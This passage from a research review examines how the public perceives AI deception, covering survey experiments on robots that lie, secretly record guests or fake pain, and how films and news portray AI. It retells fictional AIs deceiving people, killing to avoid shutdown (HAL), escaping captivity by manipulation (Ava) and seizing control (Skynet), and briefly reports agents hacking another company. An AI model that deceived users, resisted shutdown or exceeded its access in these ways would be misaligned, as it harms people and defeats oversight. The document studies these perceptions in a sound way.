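| intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

People judged the robot and the human alike when the statement was false. When it was accidentally true, fewer people said the robot had lied than said the human had, but only 143 people read those versions, so the 11-point gap could be chance. The 19-point gap in how many people thought each intended to deceive is too large to be chance. It arose mainly because more people thought the human intended to deceive when his statement was accidentally true than when it was false, and it is unclear why.

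Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true. Kneer had thought people might accept that a robot can lie but refuse to blame it because they see machines as the wrong sort of thing to blame. People sometimes hold robots to a different standard. In earlier research that Kneer cites, they thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

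The experiment shows that most people see no contradiction in the idea of a lying machine, but not that they would suspect a real machine of lying. Participants read that the robot "thinks" the manager is in, and only had to accept this as part of the story. They also couldn't answer that the robot had malfunctioned, or that the hotel had told it what to say.

In another study that Kneer describes, people had the option of saying that an AI had "knowledge" only in quotation marks, and most didn't choose this weaker description. People attribute mental states to machines less readily when the subject is art. Even those who accepted that a machine's painting was art were reluctant to say that the machine had wanted to paint it. So people who think a robot receptionist can intend to deceive a guest don't necessarily think that machines have intentions in general.

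### A white lie, a hidden camera and a sore back

Any human receptionist could have told the same lie as Ken, but a robot can also mislead people about what kind of thing it is, for example by hiding a camera or pretending to feel pain. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of deception distinguished by the philosopher John Danaher. They gave one of three stories to each of the 498 people in their final sample, recruited on Prolific.

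In the scenario for deception about the outside world, a robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago and that reminding her may be painful, so it tells her he will be home soon.

In the scenario about deception over a hidden ability, Alex rents a house through a home-sharing app and finds a robot housekeeper there. The robot seems only to clean, but it also records video while it works, including when Alex is in the house.

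In the scenario about deception over a feeling the robot doesn't have, a robot in a home goods store helps a worker called Anita carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow. Anita is concerned, so she tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place.

| Story | Average approval, from −100 to +100 | Average deceptiveness, from 0 to 100 | Said the behaviour was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
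| Telling Maria that her husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secretly recording Alex | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Complaining of soreness to Anita | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People found the white lie to Maria and the complaint to Anita about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. Of those who read about Maria, 64 justified the lie on the grounds that it prevented harm and 34 on the grounds that it spared her feelings, while only ten said that nothing could justify it. Approval still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people must have disapproved.

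The robot in Maria's story says something it knows to be false, apparently so that she will believe it. This fits the standard definition of a lie, but only 55% called the robot's behaviour deceptive, whereas 92% said that Ken had lied. People may hear "deceptive" as a criticism and avoid the word when they think the robot did the right thing. Some were also judging a behaviour other than the lie. When Rosero and colleagues asked people which behaviour they had in mind, only 110 of the 169 who read about Maria clearly identified the lie.

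About a fifth of the people who read each story were unsure about the robot in it, with no significant difference between the stories. The researchers had expected more people to be unsure about the sore robot, because scholars disagree about whether a robot that displays emotions is deceiving anyone.

The ranking may reflect these particular stories more than the three kinds of deception, since each kind appeared in only one story. Secretly filming a guest is an invasion of privacy whoever does it. The robot's complaint to Anita meant that a colleague had to carry the couch. A chatbot that says it is sorry about a cancelled train also claims a feeling it may not have, but nobody has to do its work as a result, so people might object much less.

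### Who else was deceiving

Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had engaged in deception, not whom people blamed, and the answers depended heavily on the story. Of the 161 people who read about the hidden camera, 111 named the owner or manager of the rental house and only 16 named whoever had programmed or created the robot. The study's abstract, however, says that people traced this deception to the "designers".

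In each of the other stories, at least three-quarters of people said that nobody else had deceived anyone. Thirty-six people who read about Maria and 21 who read about Anita named the programmer or developer as a deceiver. Many of the people who said the robot was only following its programming still didn't name anyone else. They may have thought that the programmers meant well, or that a robot that says it is sore isn't deceiving anybody.

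The hidden camera case differs from the others because it is easy to see who would want the recording. A landlord might want to catch guests breaking the rules, but nobody obviously gains when a robot complains about its back. This could explain why people looked for a human deceiver in that story but not in the others. It may also explain why Kneer's participants blamed the robot as much as the human, since his questions included no one else they could blame.

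### Deceiving on someone's behalf

Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, tested whether people tolerate a deceptive AI more when they benefit from the deception. They recruited 810 Americans on Mechanical Turk, of whom 424 finished the survey and passed the attention checks. Each participant read five stories in which either a person or an AI misled people while working as a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, or a spokesperson for a drug company or a government. Depending on the group, the deception benefited the participant at someone else's expense, benefited someone else at the participant's expense, or involved only other people.

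In one version of the marketing story, the AI never says anything false. It notices that many shoppers think a quarter is more than a third, because four is more than three, and uses this to make a deal look better than a competitor's. The advertisement is designed to make people believe something false, but it would not count as a lie if a lie has to be a false statement.

Participants found deception by an AI about as acceptable as deception by a person. On a scale from 0 to 10, the estimated difference was 0.02 points, and the data are hard to reconcile with a difference of more than about 0.4. Participants were also about equally willing to trust the AI and the person, and to use their services. More surprisingly, it made no detectable difference whether participants gained from the deception or were fooled by it. They may not have felt much like victims, because they were only imagining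 the deception.

Participants held whoever benefited from the deception about half a point less responsible when the deceiver was an AI rather than a human. If this also happens outside experiments, a company could escape some of the blame for a misleading advertisement by having an AI write it. But participants who read about an AI also rated the responsibility of its developers, who didn't appear in the human version. They may have held the beneficiary less responsible simply because they could assign some of the responsibility to the developers.

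Sarkadi and colleagues also found that more religious participants assigned more responsibility to the AI's makers, and they suggest that religious beliefs shape how people see such machines. But people who rated themselves as more religious gave higher ratings on all seven measures. They found the deception more acceptable and trusted the deceiver more, while also holding everyone involved more responsible for it. Some people may simply pick high numbers on any scale, as may also have happened with the ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness and trustworthiness.

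### What users make of ChatGPT's bad answers

People who use a real chatbot aren't told what it thinks. For *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US, then interviewed 12 of them. The researchers use "banal deception", a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, for cases where a technology deceives people without any goal or intention, because people are inclined to trust it and it gives them something misleading.

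The most common kind of deceptive answer was oversimplification, which 54% of respondents had encountered, followed by outdated information at 42%. The other categories were inaccurate, misleading and fabricated answers. Most of these encounters don't meet the ordinary standard for a lie, since few people would say an old guidebook lied because a restaurant in it has closed. The survey also can't measure how common such encounters are, because it included only people who said they had received deceptive responses.

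Half of the respondents held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading output, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% held users responsible. The 21% didn't necessarily think that the program meant to mislead, since people can hold a thing responsible for harm without thinking it had any intentions, as when a driver blames faulty brakes for a crash.

Nine of the 12 people interviewed said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive intentionally, because it lacks consciousness. A robotics engineer said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Only one interviewee, a civil servant, held ChatGPT solely responsible, saying he was dealing directly with it and no one else.

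Twelve people are too few to represent users in general. Their reasoning also differs from that of Kneer's participants, who could call a robot a liar without first deciding whether it was conscious. This may be partly because Ken has an obvious motive, whereas an interviewee who gets a wrong answer about marketing has no particular reason to think that ChatGPT gains anything from it. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, so the interviewees were describing much older versions of ChatGPT than people use now.

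Bad answers didn't always make people trust ChatGPT less. Some interviewees, including the engineer who called it incompetent, came to trust it more as they discovered what it was good at. Others had never expected it to be right every time, and their trust hardly changed. Four trusted it less, including a marketing manager who had asked for a list of leading figures in her industry and found that some of them didn't exist.

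Three of the four people whose trust fell had also said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive intentionally. They lost confidence in it because it was unreliable. In the survey, 54% went on using ChatGPT after a deceptive answer, 39% used it less and 7% stopped, but someone who thinks it makes mistakes could make any of these choices as easily as someone who thinks it lies.

### What polls about trust and deepfakes miss

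None of these studies used a representative sample, so they can't show how many people expect AI to deceive them on purpose. A brief search found no representative survey that measures this directly. The Future of Life Institute's question about whether AI can deceive humans comes close, but someone may know that AI can do this and still not expect their own chatbot to.

Pollsters ask about trust much more often. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans said they did not trust AI much or at all. The interviews with ChatGPT users show that people can distrust a chatbot because they think it is careless or out of date. They may also distrust the company that runs it.

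Americans also use AI for tasks where deliberate deception would be a serious problem. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 51% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll used AI tools for research, up from 37%, although most had little trust in the information AI gave them. Much of this distrust is probably about errors rather than deception. People can use a source that makes mistakes if they check the important facts, but they would be less likely to keep using one they thought was trying to fool them.

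Worry about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI, also doesn't show that people think machines lie. Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money. The fraudster knows the call is fake and wants the father to believe it, so the fraudster is lying and the software is a tool. Someone who is certain that AI has no intentions could still be very worried about deepfakes.

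Sarkadi and colleagues distinguish between a person who deceives through a machine, a machine that deceives on its own initiative, and a machine that deceives its own user. Deepfakes are normally examples of a person deceiving through a machine. Misinformation is a broader worry because it also includes false claims that nobody intended, such as a court case invented by a chatbot.

A pollster could measure the belief more directly by describing a chatbot's false answer and asking people for the most likely explanation. The options could be that the chatbot made a mistake, that the company designed it to mislead people, that it was trying to achieve something itself, or "not sure". Anna would say that the refund confirmation was a mistake, and Ben would say that the chatbot was trying to get rid of his friend. If the pollster asked only whether they trusted the chatbot, both might say no.

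## How fiction and news portray AI

Two of the theories about where people get their expectations of AI depend on what stories contain. One is that years of viewing teach people to expect machines to rebel, which would require most stories about machines to be about rebellion. The other is that one vivid story is enough, in which case people's expectations depend on how the machine in that story behaves. The artificial beings in famous stories usually turn on people, but they differ in whether they have feelings and whether they lie. Most news reports about AI cover other subjects.

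### Six artificial beings

In the two oldest stories, feelings lead to the revolt. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature from parts of dead bodies and abandons it the night it wakes. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family, who drive it away when it tries to befriend them. It later kills Victor's young brother and frames a servant, who hangs for the murder. The creature tells Victor that it was good until misery changed it, so a kinder maker might have prevented the killings.

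The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a company makes workers from artificial flesh. At first they feel neither joy nor pain. One of the company's scientists wants them to feel pain for commercial reasons, since robots that don't notice injuries keep damaging themselves. Later, a woman who pities the robots persuades him to make some of them more human, and those robots lead a revolt that leaves only one human alive. People in the Corion experiments similarly assumed that an assistant that acts on its own also has feelings.

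HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is harder to interpret. HAL predicts that part of the ship's antenna system will fail, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it, and HAL blames human error. When the astronauts discuss switching HAL off where it can't hear them, it reads their lips, then kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues. Viewers never learn whether the false prediction was a mistake or a lie, and researchers struggle to make the same distinction when a chatbot says something untrue. HAL did hide the mission's real purpose from the two men, but officials on Earth had decided to keep it secret. It is also unclear whether HAL has feelings. Early in the film, one of the astronauts tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether they are real.

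In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer network built to run American defences, comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war. It then sends a robot covered in living tissue back in time to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance. A soldier who has fought these robots says they feel no pity, remorse or fear. The robot can still lie well, and it imitates her mother's voice on the telephone to find out where Sarah is.

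In *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer named Caleb spends a week deciding whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, is conscious. Ava seems to fall in love with him, and he arranges her escape. Her maker then tells Caleb that the real test was whether she could get out by winning his sympathy. Ava kills her maker and leaves Caleb locked in the building. She may still have feelings, since a human prisoner might also flirt with a guard to escape, and Ava smiles once she is free and has nobody left to fool.

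In *Her* (2013), Theodore, a man who fakes feelings for a living by writing strangers' love letters, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a voice but no body. Samantha seems to love him too, but when he asks, she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. Eventually she and the other operating systems leave without attacking anyone. If researchers recorded only whether the AI in each film acts on its own, they would put Samantha in the same category as Skynet.

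### Counting hopes, fears and types

These works are famous but may not be typical. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* concludes that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. The report draws on workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It also describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

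Fictional AIs usually look human, partly because film-makers need actors to play them. An actor brings a human face and voice to the part, so a robot on screen can seem to have feelings that aren't in the script.

In 2019, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal published an analysis of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs, which participants in the Royal Society workshops had also discussed. AI might help people live much longer, but make them lose their humanity. It might free them from work but make them obsolete, as in *R.U.R.*, where people stop having children once robots do everything. It might satisfy every desire, including for company, and so alienate people from each other, a worry in *Her*. It might give people powerful new defences, but then enslave or destroy them, as Skynet tries to do.

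Only the last fear is mainly about a machine that defies people. Machines that lie or suffer don't have their own categories, because the pairs describe what AI might do for people or to them. A film largely about deception, like *Ex Machina*, has to be classified under alienation or uprising. The pairs classify themes but don't measure how common each one is.

In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) studied 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. They chose them with six critics and a writer from a Japanese association of science fiction professionals. Most of the AIs came from novels, and only seven from films. Experts rated traits such as friendliness, consciousness and language ability on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and two experts' ratings agreed closely. The researchers then used a statistical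 method to group the AIs with the most similar ratings, and settled on four types.

| Type | Number of AIs | Example | Average friendliness | Average consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike characters | 46 | Atom in *Astro Boy* | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Buddies, such as intelligent vehicles | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure, such as networks that run facilities | 25 | Skynet | 0.82 | 0.81 |
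| Simple machines | 18 | The robot mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 | 0.08 |

Across all 115 fictional AIs in the sample, friendliness averages 0.73 and consciousness 0.72, so most are conscious and many are friendly. A type's average can be misleading about individual members. Skynet, for example, belongs to one of the two friendliest types.

Science fiction machines that can use language also tend to be conscious. Simple machines average 0.08 for language ability, while the other three types average at least 0.74. None of the four types fits sceptics' view of ChatGPT as a fluent talker that feels nothing. Readers who know talking machines mainly from science fiction have therefore mostly read about conscious ones.

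The study can't show how often audiences see each kind of machine, because it aimed to include only the original when several works contained similar AIs. A widely imitated killer robot would count once. The researchers also recorded 20 facts about each AI, including its energy source and the number of people who made it, but not whether it deceives anyone. They rated independence from humans, and every type scored 0.87 or more, but they decided this trait didn't suit a numerical scale.

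The high friendliness scores can be consistent with a mostly dystopian genre, because a friendly machine can exist in a terrible world. In *Terminator 2* (1991), for example, a reprogrammed robot protects a boy whom Skynet is trying to kill, so the film could count as both a grim future and a portrayal of a friendly robot. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, Pintér (2026) argues that dystopias have dominated the genre since the middle of the twentieth century, because world wars, dictatorships and the threat of nuclear war made hopeful futures hard to take seriously. He names *Star Trek* as one of the few mainstream exceptions.

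### Whether Japanese robots are friendlier

People often contrast friendly Japanese robots, usually Astro Boy, with threatening Western ones, usually the Terminator. In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, a scientist builds a robot boy, Atom, to replace his dead son, and Atom grows into a hero.

Osawa and colleagues could have tested whether Japanese fiction portrays friendlier AIs than American fiction, since their sample included 55 AIs from works published in Japan and 52 from works published in the United States. They compared the four types of AI instead of the countries, but their averages still limit how large the difference can be. Even if all 55 Japanese AIs had the top score for friendliness, the other 60 would average about 0.49, the middle of the scale. The Japanese AIs in this sample may be friendlier, but the others, most of them American, can't be mostly hostile.

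Japanese experts chose the sample, which may have biased it toward the American works best known in Japan. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect a Japanese cultural background.

Both sides also have plenty of exceptions. Western stories have included helpful machines since Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has intelligent golden attendants. The killer robot is nearly as old. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) give the example of Talos, a bronze giant that protects the people of Crete by throwing boulders at approaching ships.

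The American writer Isaac Asimov disliked what he called the "Frankenstein complex" and invented laws that forbid robots to harm people or disobey them. His plots depend on robots behaving unexpectedly while following these laws. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device and complains that a US Navy report referred to them.

Among Japanese works, Chohei Kambayashi's *Yukikaze* is about an intelligent combat aircraft, and Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless* features Lacia, a humanlike machine in a world where such machines "hack" human minds through social cues, including gender. Hase also helped carry out the study with Osawa. A friendly image of AI doesn't necessarily present it as trustworthy. A reader could find Lacia much friendlier than the Terminator and still learn from the book that machines manipulate people.

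Portrayals of AI also change over time. Pintér describes a 2024 book by Paula Murphy, which found that AI characters on screen changed over more than seventy years from monsters into complex beings capable of love and self-sacrifice. To isolate a country's effect on how its stories portray AI, researchers would have to compare stories from the same decades and in the same medium, rather than a 1950s comic with a 1980s film.

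### Optimistic news and the fear of losing control

Between 1986 and 2016, optimistic articles about AI in the *New York Times* outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Fast and Horvitz (2016) found this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, for which they collected more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI and paid three people to judge each one. The newspaper covered AI much more often from late 2009, and published more articles of both kinds.

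The share of AI articles that mentioned worry about losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. But such worry had been very rare, and the researchers found only 231 mentions in the whole period, or fewer than three for every 100 paragraphs. Some of these were probably mistakes, since a paragraph counted even if only one judge thought it should. When the researchers checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of those it picked out were wrong.

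Fast and Horvitz gave both Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples of losing control, so they would have counted reports about scheming machines and rebellious machines under the same category. They had no category for machines with feelings, although "empathy" was, along with "doomsday", among the *Times* keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015.

Many scientists still think the press is against them. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that several described coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal, who named such beliefs the "Terminator Syndrome", tested the complaint by analyzing news from 1956 to 2018 with Google software that estimates whether a text is positive or negative. They found no support for it.

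Later research on the technology press also found a generally positive tone. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles published up to July 2024 by ten outlets, including *Wired* and CNET. Both positive and negative language had become more common since 2022.

The tone of a news article is a poor guide to whether it portrays machines as having minds. An upbeat article about a robot dog that "decides" where to walk suggests that the machine has a will of its own, but a gloomy article about the electricity chatbots use does not.

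An average can also hide a small number of frightening stories. The Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines. The researchers blame alarmist language for some of the public's fear of AI, relying on the idea that frightening headlines can influence people even when they are a fairly small part of coverage. If so, they and Garvey could both be right about the news, although headlines alone can't show how readers reacted.

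### Which dangers make the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines the dangers of AI that news articles report, rather than the articles' tone. The researchers collected 31,252 online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to pick out the 12,385 that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. The model's results largely matched the researchers' own for 300 effects they had sorted themselves.

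Of the American articles about negative effects, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31% covered people misusing AI, and 20% covered the failures and dangers of AI systems themselves. An article could count in more than one category. In polls, more Americans also worry about misuse than about the systems themselves. The news may not have caused this worry, since reporters could be writing about what already concerns their readers.

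Articles about a machine that pursues its own goals, deceives people or suffers would mostly fall into the category for AI systems themselves. That category also includes ordinary malfunctions, so at most about 20% of the American articles about harm presented such a machine as the danger, and the real share was probably much smaller. This estimate excludes articles that don't involve harm, such as a heart-warming report about a widower and his companion chatbot. Readers may be most likely to come across the idea that AI has feelings in articles like these.

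Two other categories are mostly unrelated to AI deception or autonomy. Misinformation, which 19.5% of the American articles covered, need not involve a machine that lies. The rarest category, at 9.3% across the six countries, included "loss of human agency", which means people relying on AI too much, as when doctors accept its advice without checking it, and has little to do with machines seizing control.

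Outlets can also mean very different things by danger from AI systems themselves. Allaham and colleagues' examples from left-leaning American outlets are about weak safeguards, such as the complaint that ChatGPT has no real moral compass, while their examples from right-leaning outlets are about AI annihilating humankind or escaping human control. Yet *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI, largely because they worried that it would magnify social biases. So an outlet can be very critical of AI while seldom mentioning rebellion.

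The researchers could download only about a sixth of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. Their collection also ends almost two years before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked another company, so stories about AI acting on its own may be more common now.

### Who gets quoted

More recent research also suggests that leading newspapers write little about machine uprisings. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed articles from three high-profile American dailies. The tone was mostly cautious, and reporters focused on AI's everyday uses and current effects rather than speculation about the future.

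*Disappointment or hype?* reports that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. The choice of sources may not have caused this difference, because the articles may also have covered different kinds of events. A reporter covering a product launch, for example, has reasons both to interview the company and to write positively.

Researchers disagree about how easily journalists accept what companies tell them. The Reuters Institute says research gives some support to the view that coverage is often uncritical. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found more critical reporting than earlier accounts had assumed. The study covered the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. These are prestigious newspapers with the staff to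 question a company's claims, which may partly explain the finding.

None of these studies counted how often the people quoted say that an AI feels, deceives or has goals. Hype and cautious reporting are mostly about a separate question, whether a product works. An article that quotes only the maker of a companion chatbot could report the chatbot's price and number of users accurately and still leave readers thinking that it cares about them.

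## Whether fiction and news change what people expect

Few Americans now think first of a film when they think of AI. In February 2026, researchers asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

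People seem to have associated AI with robots and fiction more often before ChatGPT. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 for the first thing they thought of about AI. About 29% mentioned robots and 11% mentioned AI from science fiction. The wording may explain part of the difference from Pew's results, because Pew asked for a technology and a film isn't one. But the drop is also what we would expect if people use stories as a model for AI only until they encounter real AI.

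In 2020, people who associated AI with science fiction were no more hostile to it than others. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. People who mentioned science fiction scored 0.03 points lower than otherwise similar people who didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who described AI as dangerous or out of control scored 0.26 points lower. Only 56 of the 1,936 respondents mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over.

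### Knowing the Terminator

Many people who write about AI blame films for the public's fears. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

The films are famous. *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, cites a 2019 survey that asked Germans aged 16 and over which AI machines they knew from films, books or comics. The Terminator appeared in 76% of answers, and the other best-known machine was the friendly R2-D2 from *Star Wars*.

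But people can know a character without believing that anything like it will exist, as most people do with Dracula. According to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a survey of 1,004 people for Germany's digital industry association, 20% of Germans believed that machines would take over the world. Even if everyone in that 20% knew the Terminator, more than half of Germans would know the character and not expect a takeover. In a later survey by Bitkom (2026), 69% saw AI more as an opportunity and 27% more as a danger.

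Films could still have had an effect that these figures don't show. If nearly everyone has picked up the idea of a machine uprising, from the films or from other people's jokes about them, fans and non-fans may be equally afraid. Researchers who compare the two groups would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the films had no effect.

Pintér describes an argument by the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger that scientists use science fiction as an "alibi", because blaming films for the public's worries lets them avoid answering its objections. In an earlier study, Kitzinger and Emma Hughes ran 20 focus groups in Britain and interviewed 45 of the participants again. People often mentioned science fiction when they discussed new technologies, but many did so ironically or as a quick way to make a point, so people who mention it aren't necessarily frightened. The groups discussed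 genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology rather than AI, and people may be less ironic about machines that talk.

### Surveys of viewers

Pollsters have tested the claim by asking people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI or robots. Besides Brewer and colleagues, three teams did this in the United States: Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, and Karim Nader and colleagues. Pintér summarises all these surveys. Some of the figures come from Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*.

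| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter (2018) | 1,000 US adults, 2013 | People who consumed more science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons |
| Liang and Lee (2017) | 1,541 US adults, 2015 | People who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of autonomous robots and AI (correlation of 0.06) |
| Nader and colleagues (2022) | US online survey | People who got information about AI from entertainment were 1.39 times as likely to believe it could take their jobs, and 1.39 times as likely to believe it could carry out surveillance |
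| Brewer and colleagues (2022) | 1,936 US adults, 2020 | No significant relationship between watching science fiction and supporting AI (0.04 points for each step up in viewing) |

Liang and Lee found a weak correlation, 0.06, between viewing and fear. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, so differences in viewing account for only 0.36% of the differences in fear. The correlation is statistically significant only because the sample was large.

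Young and Carpenter found a stronger relationship, especially among people who had been thinking about science fiction just before they answered. They also found that fans of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than fans of *Star Trek*. This is some evidence that the content of a story matters, although people choose which series to watch. Someone who doesn't expect a robot soldier to rebel may still oppose it because it would carry out any order, including one to shoot civilians.

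Carpenter reports that support for a campaign to ban autonomous weapons was the same whether a survey called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". The activists' term "killer robots" might be expected to frighten people by reminding them of films, but she concluded that people fear the machines themselves, whatever they are called. In a reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. People's views seem to respond more to arguments about what the weapons are for than to a frightening name.

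If the ratio of 1.39 from Nader and colleagues compares odds, as such ratios usually do, the effect is modest, equivalent to 58% of one group holding a belief compared with 50% of another. The beliefs were also fairly realistic, since companies can use software with no will of its own to replace workers or watch people. Pintér reports that many participants thought AI could replace human workers but couldn't feel emotions, so films about machines with feelings had apparently not persuaded them.

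A British survey measured how people react to ideas found in fiction. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal (2019) presented a representative sample with eight common narratives about AI, based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in 300 works. According to Pintér, only the hopes of a life without work and of a much longer life made people more excited than worried. People were therefore more worried than excited about the other two hopes, that AI would satisfy their desires or give them powerful defences. The survey can't establish whether the worry came from fiction or from experience. A bookkeeper, for example, might worry about becoming obsolete after seeing accounting software improve.

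Age differences don't settle whether fiction changes what people expect of AI, either. Pintér describes an Italian survey in which people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. The researchers partly blamed dark films and series such as *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror*. Yet in Bitkom's 2026 survey, 81% of Germans aged 16 to 29 saw AI as more of an opportunity, compared with 58% of those aged 65 and over. Young Germans have access to the same films and series, although the two surveys used different questions and were several years apart.

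### How self-selection can reverse a result

People who like technology may both watch more science fiction and favour AI. Researchers call this self-selection, because viewers choose what they watch. It can create a correlation between watching science fiction and favouring AI even if the films have no effect, or it can hide a real effect.

Suppose that 100 people love technology and another 100 are indifferent to it. Sixty of the enthusiasts watch a lot of science fiction, compared with 20 of the others. Regardless of how much they watch, 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others favour AI.

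| | In favour of AI, among viewers | In favour of AI, among non-viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Others | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Everyone | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 120 (53%) |

In this example, science fiction viewers are 17 points more likely than non-viewers to favour AI, although no film has changed anyone's mind. The gap exists because enthusiasts make up three-quarters of viewers but only a third of non-viewers.

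Now suppose that films do frighten people, turning six of the enthusiastic viewers and two of the other viewers against AI. Support among viewers falls to 48 out of 80, or 60%. This is still higher than the 53% among non-viewers, so a pollster could conclude that science fiction makes people like AI, even though it turned eight viewers against it.

Self-selection can also make films seem to cause more fear than they do. People who already distrust the armed forces may enjoy a film in which a military computer starts a nuclear war. Science fiction fans would then be more opposed to autonomous weapons even if no film had influenced them. This may be one reason why fans were more hostile than other people in Young and Carpenter's survey about weapons but not in Brewer and colleagues' survey about AI in general.

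Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing enthusiasts with other enthusiasts, as in the rows of the table, but only if they have measured enthusiasm. Liang and Lee accounted for demographic differences such as age, but people of the same age and sex can still feel very differently about technology.

### The same people six months later

Brewer and colleagues got closer to establishing cause and effect by interviewing 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020. They used people's viewing habits in March to predict their support for AI in the autumn, adjusting for their support in March. A science fiction viewer who supported AI equally in both interviews would therefore not count as evidence that science fiction persuades people.

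How often people watched science fiction did not predict whether their support for AI rose or fell. The estimated change in support was 0.02 points (standard error 0.03) for each of the three steps up in viewing, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

After accounting for their answers in March, people who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable than those who rarely did. The researchers attribute this to the mostly positive tone of the coverage. During the study, 55% of news about AI presented it as a way to improve life and 33% as dangerous or out of control.

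People's own descriptions of AI differ from the balance of the news, however. When respondents said what came to mind about AI, 13% described it as a danger and 9% as progress. Those who followed technology news more often were more likely to give either kind of answer. News may therefore give people both hopes and fears about AI, even if it makes them more favourable overall.

The effect of science fiction seemed to depend on what else people did. To test this, the researchers let the effect of viewing vary with how often people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. If both habits run from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day), each step up in science fiction viewing goes with the following change in support:

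0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

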